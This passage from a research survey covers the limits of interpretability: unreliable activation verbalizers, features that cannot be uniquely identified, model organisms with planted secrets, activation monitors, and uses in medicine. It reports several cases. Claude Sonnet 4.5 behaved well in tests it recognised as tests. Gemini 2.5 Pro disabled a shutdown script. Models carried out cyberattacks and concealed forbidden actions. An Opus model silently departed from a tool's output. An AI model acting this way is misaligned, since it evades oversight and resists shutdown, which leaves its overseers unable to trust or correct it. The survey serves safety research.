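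A few true details may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Even the false guesses usually included the correct last word of the text, and an NLA that Zhang and Turner trained only on guesses about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. False details can also help if they are close to the truth. A description that names the wrong Korean king still indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

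Training does remove text that doesn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial guess, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation and took up space in descriptions of limited length.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction score could not establish that a description is true, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation. They imagine a description that makes two claims: the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score, and replacing it with a false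 purpose would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. But the effect was noisy, and removing false claims related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstruction score measures closeness rather than truth. The experiment covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing or why.

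In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA with false alternatives, one at a time, and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the replacements made it noticeably worse. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but most details could evidently be false without much effect on the reconstruction score.

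Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer produced false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of this wording. These results show that the training objective permits private codes, although the paraphrasing tests on Claude found little sign of them.

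Anthropic advises treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that such testing works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check a description of a planned rhyme by changing the rhyme, but they have no independent record of whether a released model suspects it is being tested or has a hidden goal.

### Whether a verbalizer only guesses the text

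A verbalizer could also produce a good description by reconstructing the model's input text from the activation and then interpreting that text itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound. For the spider sentence, a verbalizer might recover "the animal that spins webs" and infer that the animal is a spider. Its description would then contain "spider" even if the original model had never represented that concept.

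This is a serious possibility because, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, the last activation almost always determines the whole prompt in principle. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the source word for word. They usually can't reproduce all of it, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited the descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and trained on longer texts.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the idea by keeping the text the same and changing the model. As in the activation oracle test, they trained models to keep a secret word. They made three copies of each of four open models, each with a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and read the activations with a verbalizer trained only on the original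 model.

At the tokens where the text was identical, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that only guessed the text would have given the same answers for all three copies. The verbalizer also couldn't have learned the secret words from its own training, which avoids the problem in the test with the invented Oxford study.

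In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found further evidence by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative tokens were in the fixed preamble before the user's message.

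The researchers also had the verbalizers describe sums such as king + woman − man, using activations instead of word vectors. When the activations came from the words' own tokens, the descriptions named the expected answer ("queen" in this example) 80 to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. No single text produces such a vector, so the verbalizer must have been responding to its direction. Together these experiments show that verbalizers can recover more than the surrounding text, although any particular detail could still be a guess. The secret words were also unusually easy targets, because the researchers had trained each model to retain one word.

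### Attempts to make descriptions more truthful

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each with length 1. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions. But if the reconstructor then predicts "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Predicting any of the four directions without a description also gives an average of 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

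Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives both the description and a noisy copy of the activation to the reconstructor, which must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough to show that the original was right. The table compares the two methods on the same models. Accuracy is the share of questions about the source text that a language model answered correctly using only the description.

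| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims without losing much information about the text, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The descriptions were also slightly worse for predicting whether the Qwen and Apertus models would answer or refuse a request. The new reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

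Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During training, linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, new verbalizers stated the facts correctly only 44 to 46% of the time, up from nearly zero.

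On Pythia, RECAP helped mainly by letting a separate probe check the verbalizer's claims. The probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited false descriptions to get the best possible reconstruction score, the probe still reached 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance. But developers have to choose the facts in advance and retrain the model, so RECAP can't verify an unexpected claim about a model that already exists.

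*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training activation oracles on better conversations, on text written by the model itself, and on activations from several layers and tokens at once. According to the paper, these changes will probably solve only part of the problem.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a check that works on existing NLAs. A researcher edits one claim about what the model is doing, runs both versions through the reconstructor and steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. A true claim could still fail this check. Replacing the activation outright with the "mouse" version had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku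 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

### What one description can support

Readers can put some trust in a description's general subject but very little in its names, quotations and numbers. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner cite accuracies of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They tested this only for claims about the text, which are easy to check against the text itself. A verbalizer could just as easily repeat a mistaken idea about the model's motives.

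A model may be representing something that a description of its activations doesn't mention. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because the 50 random tokens could miss the relevant passage. Describing every token often takes too much compute, since Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation. Torrielli and colleagues found that choosing tokens by their place in the conversation can help. On three of their four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens was 95.8% as successful at finding a threat as describing them all. A verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

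Claims about what a model intends need separate evidence. In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked the model to compute a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and they mentioned deception at the token where it gave its answer. A separate analysis of the model's features confirmed that it had calculated 491 in advance and relied on that result more than on the tool's. The researchers thought the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone, because the descriptions mentioned deception only at that token, but the feature analysis did not test this.

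## Why there is no agreed mapping from activations to concepts

Lenses, dictionaries, neuron descriptions and verbalizers can yield different interpretations of the same activation. Speech-recognition researchers can check their systems' output against human transcripts, but nobody has a collection of activations with known meanings to check these interpretations against. Even with such a collection, several sets of concepts might describe the same activations equally well, and some of what a model uses might have no name. A partial mapping also wouldn't show what it had missed.

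### No answer key

People can't label activations by looking at them, and a model's own report about its activations is another output that needs explaining. Researchers often label the text instead, for example as Spanish or as narrated by a nurse, and check whether a method recovers that label from the activations. These labels can't cover what the model adds to the text, such as a planned rhyme or an inference that it may be being tested. Reading activations would be most useful for finding this added content.

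Researchers therefore also plant secrets, such as a hidden goal, in models. They write documents or conversations that reflect the secret and fine-tune a model on them. After checking that the model's behaviour has changed as intended, they give it to investigators who don't know the secret and count how often the investigators find it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after laboratory animals such as the fruit fly. The models with secret words and the one trained on an invented Oxford study are examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) value these models because they let researchers study worrying behaviour with a known ground truth.

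Methods that succeed on planted content may not work on content that a model acquired in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject may leave an unusually strong trace. In the secret-word experiments, researchers could also subtract the original model's activations to make the word stand out, but an auditor looking for a suspected hidden goal in a released model has no copy that lacks only that goal. Nanda and colleagues worry that research on such artificial models may be finding quirks that won't generalise. They also describe a lie detector that could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, because it catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now".

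A planted secret also gives researchers an incomplete answer key. They know what they tried to teach the model, but not which activations contain it or in what form. If a verbalizer's description of the activation at some token omits the secret, the verbalizer may have missed it, or the activation may not contain it. Researchers can plant only what they can put into words or examples.

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of an agreed mapping by testing predictions. If a direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing one direction greatly reduced refusals and adding it increased them. Nanda and colleagues consider such a change in behaviour better evidence for an interpretation than finding that the examples that most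 strongly activate a feature seem to match its label. Interpretability is therefore slow but not impossible without an agreed mapping, since researchers can test one claim at a time. However, these tests can't distinguish between two descriptions that make the same predictions.

### Many descriptions of the same numbers

Suppose an activation has two entries, and French text increases the first while legal text increases the second. One researcher describes activations with the directions F = (1, 0) and L = (0, 1). Another rotates both by 45 degrees and uses A = (0.71, 0.71) and B = (−0.71, 0.71).

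| Activation | In terms of F and L | In terms of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 F | 0.71 A − 0.71 B |
| (0, 1) | 1 L | 0.71 A + 0.71 B |
| (3, 1) | 3 F + 1 L | 2.83 A − 1.41 B |

Both descriptions are exact apart from rounding, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. A measures roughly the total French and legal content, and B measures how much more legal than French the text is. Statisticians call a description non-identifiable when several descriptions fit the data equally well. Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument changed the numbers, but here only the description changes.

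The pattern of activations can sometimes show which directions to use. If most texts are French or legal but not both, the activations lie along two straight lines, and only the directions F (French) and L (legal) describe each activation with a single number. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this. But if the two strengths vary independently and follow the same normal distribution, the activations form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and no method that uses only the activations can distinguish F and L from other directions. If nearly all French texts are also legal texts, and vice versa, the activations cluster near the diagonal between F and L. A sparse method will then select A, the direction along that diagonal, even if the model treats the two subjects separately.

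The model's later layers provide more evidence. For example, a neuron there that reads only the first entry would be a reason to prefer F. But Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several explanations can survive such tests. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One such function is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

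Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of explaining a network. When they looked for a circuit and then interpreted it, they found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for parts of the network that behaved like its steps under intervention, several algorithms fit, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. Sutter and colleagues found similar ambiguity in language models when they allowed very flexible maps between the network and the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the network.

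Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A language model's behaviour on millions of texts would rule out many more explanations, but there are also far more possible explanations to test.

### Conditions for finding the right features

Theorists have worked out conditions under which a unique mapping exists. *From Superposition to Sparse Codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) combines two results. The first is that a network trained to classify its inputs should recover the underlying features up to a linear transformation, meaning that each activation is a weighted sum of the true feature strengths. The second, from a branch of signal processing called compressed sensing, is that if at most k of n features are active at once, researchers can recover their strengths from a number of dimensions proportional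 to k × ln(n/k). With 25 active features out of 100,000, k × ln(n/k) is 25 × ln 4,000 ≈ 207, so a model with 3,584 dimensions would have enough even if the constant of proportionality were 10.

That calculation assumes that researchers already know the features' directions. To learn the directions too, they need the features to be sparse and to occur in enough different combinations. The algorithm also has to find the right solution, which leading SAEs mostly failed to do on artificial activations with known features.

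Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, relate activations to concepts more directly. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate both a passage and its next token, and that each concept takes one of a limited set of values. They then prove that if a model predicts the next token as well as possible, its final activation for a passage x is approximately

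f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b.

Here ℓ(x) lists the log-probability of every value of every concept, given the passage. The matrix A mixes these log-probabilities, and b is a fixed offset. According to this result, the activation encodes how likely each value of each concept is, given the passage.

The proof has three conditions. The differences between unembedding vectors must span the activation space, which is a mild requirement. Replacing one next token with another must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. And the passage must leave almost no doubt about any of the concepts. This last condition seems the hardest to meet, because ordinary text is often ambiguous. "Great, another meeting" could be sincere or sarcastic, and we might want to read an activation precisely to learn which reading the model assigns a higher probability.

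Even if the conditions hold, finding ℓ(x) means undoing A, and Liu and colleagues note that many solutions give the same activations, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions. They therefore look for solutions in which few concepts are present at once. Their method requires the probabilities to be sparse, not their logarithms. A concept that is certainly present has probability 1 and logarithm 0, while one with a probability of 1% has logarithm −4.6. An SAE treats values near zero as inactive, so if it recovered the logarithms, it would treat the certain concept as inactive and the unlikely one as active.

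Their method did better than SAEs on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, including in a test on 113 datasets. But they accept that several sparse solutions may fit equally well, and that some may capture noise. They evaluated the results against linear probes trained on pairs of texts that differ in one chosen concept, so human labels were still the ground truth. The theorem also defines concepts as things people can interpret, so we can't use it to determine whether a model uses any others.

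Non-identifiability is a strong objection to calling any one dictionary the model's true list of concepts, but a weaker objection to individual features. Many features in the GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared in nearly every training run, which would be surprising if each were an arbitrary choice among equally good ones. However, all the runs could share a bias of the method.

### Concepts without names

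Pierucci and colleagues ask whether models also use xeno-representations, which are distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. This idea is stronger than saying that an AI system might be more capable than people, have goals they don't share, or propose scientific ideas they were unlikely to think of, because people could still understand all of those. It also requires more than a missing word, since English speakers can see the difference between lighter and darker blue without having the separate words that Russian has for them.

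If a model's internal state is idealised as continuous, it has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some of its properties cannot be described. All finite descriptions could in principle go in one endless list, but the properties are too numerous for any list. Real activations are finite, but they still have far more possible properties than texts of ordinary length can describe. At 16 bits per number, an activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 57,344 bits and therefore 2^57,344 possible values. Every set of these values is a possible property, which gives 2 to the power of 2^57,344 properties. Texts of 1,000 letters and spaces can pick out at most about 2^4,755 of them.

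Almost all of these properties are arbitrary groupings that would be useless to any model, so we can learn very little about trained models from the comparison. Pierucci and colleagues themselves treat the existence of xeno-representations as an empirical question.

The best evidence so far comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for directions in its activations that separate the lines of play it chose from ones it rejected. They treated each direction as a possible concept and kept it only if it passed two tests. First, training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept had to improve its choices in new positions of the same kind. Second, the direction had to be easier to build from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than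 from those on human games, which suggested that the concept was new to people.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero chose in them, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions, after learning from examples rather than definitions. There were only four players, and practice may explain part of the improvement.

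A network can therefore use concepts that experts had not formulated, though the experts were able to understand these concepts. Language models may have fewer such concepts than AlphaZero because they are trained to predict what people write, and representing the concepts that people write with can help them do that. Representing regularities in text that nobody has noticed could still improve their predictions.

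Most existing methods would tend to miss a concept without a name, because they start from labels or give their results in words. Analyses of SAE features and neurons don't start from human concepts, and some of the features they find have no convincing description. Such a feature might represent an unnamed concept, but it could also seem indescribable because of a poor decomposition or careless labeling. Pierucci and colleagues propose separating the task of locating a representation from that of saying what it means. Researchers could then identify a representation only by its coordinates and still establish when it is active and what changes when they alter it.

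Nobody knows how much of what a language model represents has no name, so the seriousness of this obstacle is unclear. It may not matter much when people can learn from examples to predict when a feature will be active and what it will do. It matters more for safety monitoring, because people choose the categories a monitor looks for, such as deception or manipulation, and a model's behavior might depend on a distinction that fits none of them.

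### Why a clean reading can't rule something out

An investigator needs only one well-supported finding to show that a model has a hidden goal, but showing that it has none is much harder, because the method may have missed it. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 podcast interview with Neel Nanda, summarizes a modest target for interpretability as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and says other techniques would have to fill the gaps.

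Suppose a method can never detect one concept in ten, and each reading independently has a one in ten chance of missing any of the others. If a model has a hidden goal, a single reading misses it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Three readings all miss it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.10, and more readings can't bring this below 0.1. If one model in 100 has such a goal and the method never raises false alarms, an auditor who keeps finding nothing can lower the estimated chance that the model has a hidden goal to about one in 1,000, but no further.

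Nobody knows what share of concepts a method fails to detect, because measuring it would require a complete list of the concepts the model uses, and no such list exists. A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a method has found most of them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the model's prediction error by only a small fraction of a unit. Rare features have especially little effect on the average error. For example, the trigger for a hidden behaviour could easily matter at only one token in a million. If losing it raises the error at that token by 5, the average error rises by only 0.000005.

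A small increase in prediction error can also mean a large loss of ability. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made a model predict no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that it is hard to convert errors into computing power precisely.

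Even a perfect dictionary from activations to concepts would not guarantee that a model is safe. A model could build a harmful plan from concepts that each look harmless. A goal that affects the model only in certain situations may also leave no trace in the activations that an auditor records. To rule out such a goal, the auditor would have to understand how the weights produce activations for inputs that nobody has tried. This is the most serious obstacle to guaranteeing safety, but it matters much less for explaining something a model has already done.

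### Whether complete understanding is the right goal

Some researchers still want to understand networks completely. testingthewaters quotes Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper, which compares this original goal to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on this.

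If most neurons mainly do one thing, as Cammarata claims, complete understanding could be closer than most researchers thought. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire. But other researchers dispute how much the results show, and testingthewaters notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures.

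Another view is that researchers shouldn't ask for a complete translation. If several decompositions fit the activations and predict the same behaviour, there may be no fact about which one the model uses, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a single correct list of its concepts. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. Narrower questions, such as whether a model relied on the concept "spider" to answer "8", can still have definite answers even if there is no unique way to divide up the rest of the activation.

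### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed with progress, including their own. SAEs still made substantial errors that showed no sign of going away. Superposition might spread features across several layers, and models often compensate when researchers disable a component. Current models also use tools, work through many steps, and sample each word with some randomness, so a full explanation would have to cover much more than a single pass through the layers. The team didn't rule out that reverse-engineering could succeed with more time.

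It now chooses a practical problem, finds a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

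The researchers found a serious flaw in the model's tests without having a full account of the model. But the 8% figure is hard to interpret because steering can cause misbehaviour as a side effect, and Nanda and colleagues call separating this from the intended effect a core difficulty. Steering with several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it attempt blackmail.

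In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team didn't need activations to investigate this. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

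Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another reply answered that most progress comes from small improvements. A longer critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that judging interpretability by the same measures as simpler methods rewards whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything.

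These critics' concern about incentives is reasonable, especially since the DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is working. But the team's experience with SAEs supports the change. By its own account, it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, because it was measuring reconstruction and sparsity. It learned much more when it tried to use SAEs for something. The approach of Lindsey's team at Anthropic might satisfy both sides. That team explores freely and usually turns to an objective task only at the end, to check its findings.

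### Anthropic's monitors and unwritten reasoning

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to break models into interpretable components and explain how they interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models have done things that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

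Lindsey's other main reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. The investigation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown worked because the model had written its confusion down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps could also make a harmful decision that way, though these findings don't show that the models are hiding anything.

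The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Anthropic uses monitors that read activations in its production systems. These monitors build on verbalizers, tools that translate activations into text, which have advanced faster than attempts at a complete explanation. Lindsey says that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because verbalizers invent details, someone has to check an alarm before acting on it, and a monitor that raises no alarm may have missed a problem. Monitors can still catch things that reading the model's output would miss. But if models write down less of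 their reasoning, people will have less independent evidence for checking what the monitors report.

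## What the opacity means for medicine

A doctor who acts on a language model's advice needs a way to tell when the advice is wrong. If researchers could read activations reliably, a hospital might catch a model's mistake before it reached a patient, or even correct it. Medicine is also a good field for testing these methods, because physicians can often agree on the right answer to a clinical question.

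### A triage assistant that misses hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and asked whether each contained a hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had judged that 144 of the cases contained hazards, ranging from drug interactions to suicide risk. The model answered in its own words, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this count, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, a sensitivity of 45%, and 40 of the 256 benign ones.

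The researchers then averaged each case's activations over all its tokens and trained linear probes to predict the physicians' labels. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtracted 45.1% from 98.2% and called the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

The two numbers measure different things, so this difference has no clear meaning. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that a detector flags at one threshold, while AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It was 96.25%, so the probe got 15 of the 400 cases wrong. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have caught 129 of 144, or 90%, and the gap in sensitivity would still be at least 44 points.

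Part of that gap exists because the program's list of phrases left out wording the model often used, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined list raised the model's sensitivity to 73%, which still leaves a gap of at least 17 points.

### What the probe may have detected

The cases came from two sources, and most of the hazards came from only one of them.

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases |
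|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe that detected only the source, and nothing about medicine, would do quite well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. It would flag 132 of the 144 hazards (92%) and leave 188 of the 256 benign cases (73%) unflagged. For a detector with only yes-or-no outputs, the AUROC is the average of these two shares.

The probe must have learned more than to label every physician-written case a hazard. That rule would have gotten 132 of the 200 cases right, while the probe got at least 185 right, since it made only 15 errors in all. But a single physician wrote those cases and may have worded the hazards differently from the benign ones. The result is almost uninformative about real messages, because the probe could have missed all 12 real hazards and still made only 15 errors. Basu and colleagues do not report the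 probe's results separately for the two sources.

The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer. An activation there reflects little more than the token itself, so an average over all the tokens is close to a list of the words in the message. Words such as "overdose" may be nearly enough to pick out the hazards. In that case the probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model has computed whether a patient is in danger. The study doesn't include a classifier based on word counts, which would have shown how much the model adds.

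### Four attempts to correct it

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the models act on the information. One attempt used Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. The other three changed Qwen's activations. One of these clamped features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and two added a direction equal to the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. The Steerling figures below cover only the physician-written cases.

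| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Clamping SAE features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding the direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding the direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching off hazard-related concepts shouldn't help a model notice hazards, and switching off random concepts worked about as well. The changes in Steerling's answers therefore probably came from disturbing the model in general.

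The SAE test is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The researchers trained 16,384 features on only 62,662 activations, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token. An SAE that other researchers trained on the same family of model allowed 64. Editing the features didn't change any hazard's category at either strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but a simpler explanation is that the features hadn't isolated anything meaningful. The edit may also have been too weak to matter, since editing random features didn't change any categories either.

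The direction at layer 23 did best, correcting 24% of the missed hazards. At half the strength, it clearly beat a random direction, which corrected three missed hazards but made the model miss nine it had previously detected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could repeat that comparison at full strength. The 24% may still be an overestimate, because they tested the direction on the same hazards they used to compute it. They also don't report how steering affected the benign cases, which matters because a direction that made the model flag every message would correct all the missed hazards and lose no detections, but would be useless for triage.

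Basu and colleagues found that reading information from a model is much easier than making the model use it, which fits the earlier experiments in which models ignored what a lens or probe could read. They therefore suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. About 6% of their real messages were hazards. At that rate, a monitor that caught 90% of hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of benign messages would catch 54 of the 60 hazards in 1,000 messages and raise 47 false alarms. A clinic might well accept that, but with only 12 real hazards in the study, nobody knows whether a probe would come close to those rates.

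### Different answers to the same question

A model can also change its answer when a question is reworded, which no single answer reveals. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image along with text, on 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 reworded the questions, and a second model discarded rewordings that changed the meaning, leaving 92,856 rewordings. Depending on the model and the hospital, between 3% and 37% of them changed a yes-or-no answer. MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, answered yes to "Can you see cardiomegaly?" and no to "Is there evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette?", although both ask whether the heart is enlarged.

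Greater consistency didn't always mean greater reliance on the X-ray. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma 27B changed its answer about half as often as the smaller 4B model. But it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, compared with 66% for the 4B model. Some of that agreement would be expected even from a model that uses the X-ray, since "no" can be correct for a healthy chest and is sensible for a blank image.

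To find out what changes inside MedGemma 4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan used an SAE that Google had trained on the general-purpose Gemma model. One feature at layer 17, number 3818, responded to formal wording. Its activation reached 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and only 23 for "Big heart?". When it was active, the model tended to answer no, although in one of the five examples they print, the model answered yes to the formal wording and no to the other. In 158 pairs of questions on which the model had contradicted itself, they removed the change in this feature from the reworded version. On average this undid 45% of the shift in the model's preference between yes and no, and in 23 pairs it restored the original answer. The feature therefore contributes to many contradictions but rarely causes one alone.

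Setting the feature to zero for every question also reduced the share of questions with at least one contradictory answer, from 15.6% to 10.8%, though accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Removing a comparison feature of similar strength did almost nothing. This is better evidence than the triage study offers that editing one feature can improve a medical model. But the test covered 4,407 questions from the American dataset, and only 3,266 of that dataset's questions are in the filtered benchmark, so the test probably included some rewordings that changed the question's meaning.

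Rewriting every question into the fixed form "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" lowered the rate of contradictory answers to 12.4% without editing the activations. If the model always picks its most likely answer, two questions rewritten into the same sentence must get the same reply, so the remaining contradictions must have come from questions that the rewriting program missed or rewrote differently. A better program could remove nearly all of them, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

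### Race in clinical notes

A hospital would want to know about some influences on a model's answers even when the answers look reasonable. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features related to race in two Gemma 2 models as the models processed hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned the patient's race. The feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

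This feature responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. The researchers had to look at clinical text to learn this, because labels written for general text often didn't fit. For example, a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements in the clinical notes.

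The researchers next strengthened the feature for Black patients while the model judged whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The prompt told the model to state the patient's race first, and when the feature for Black patients was strengthened, the model usually wrote that the patient was Black. None of the reasons it then gave for its judgment mentioned race.

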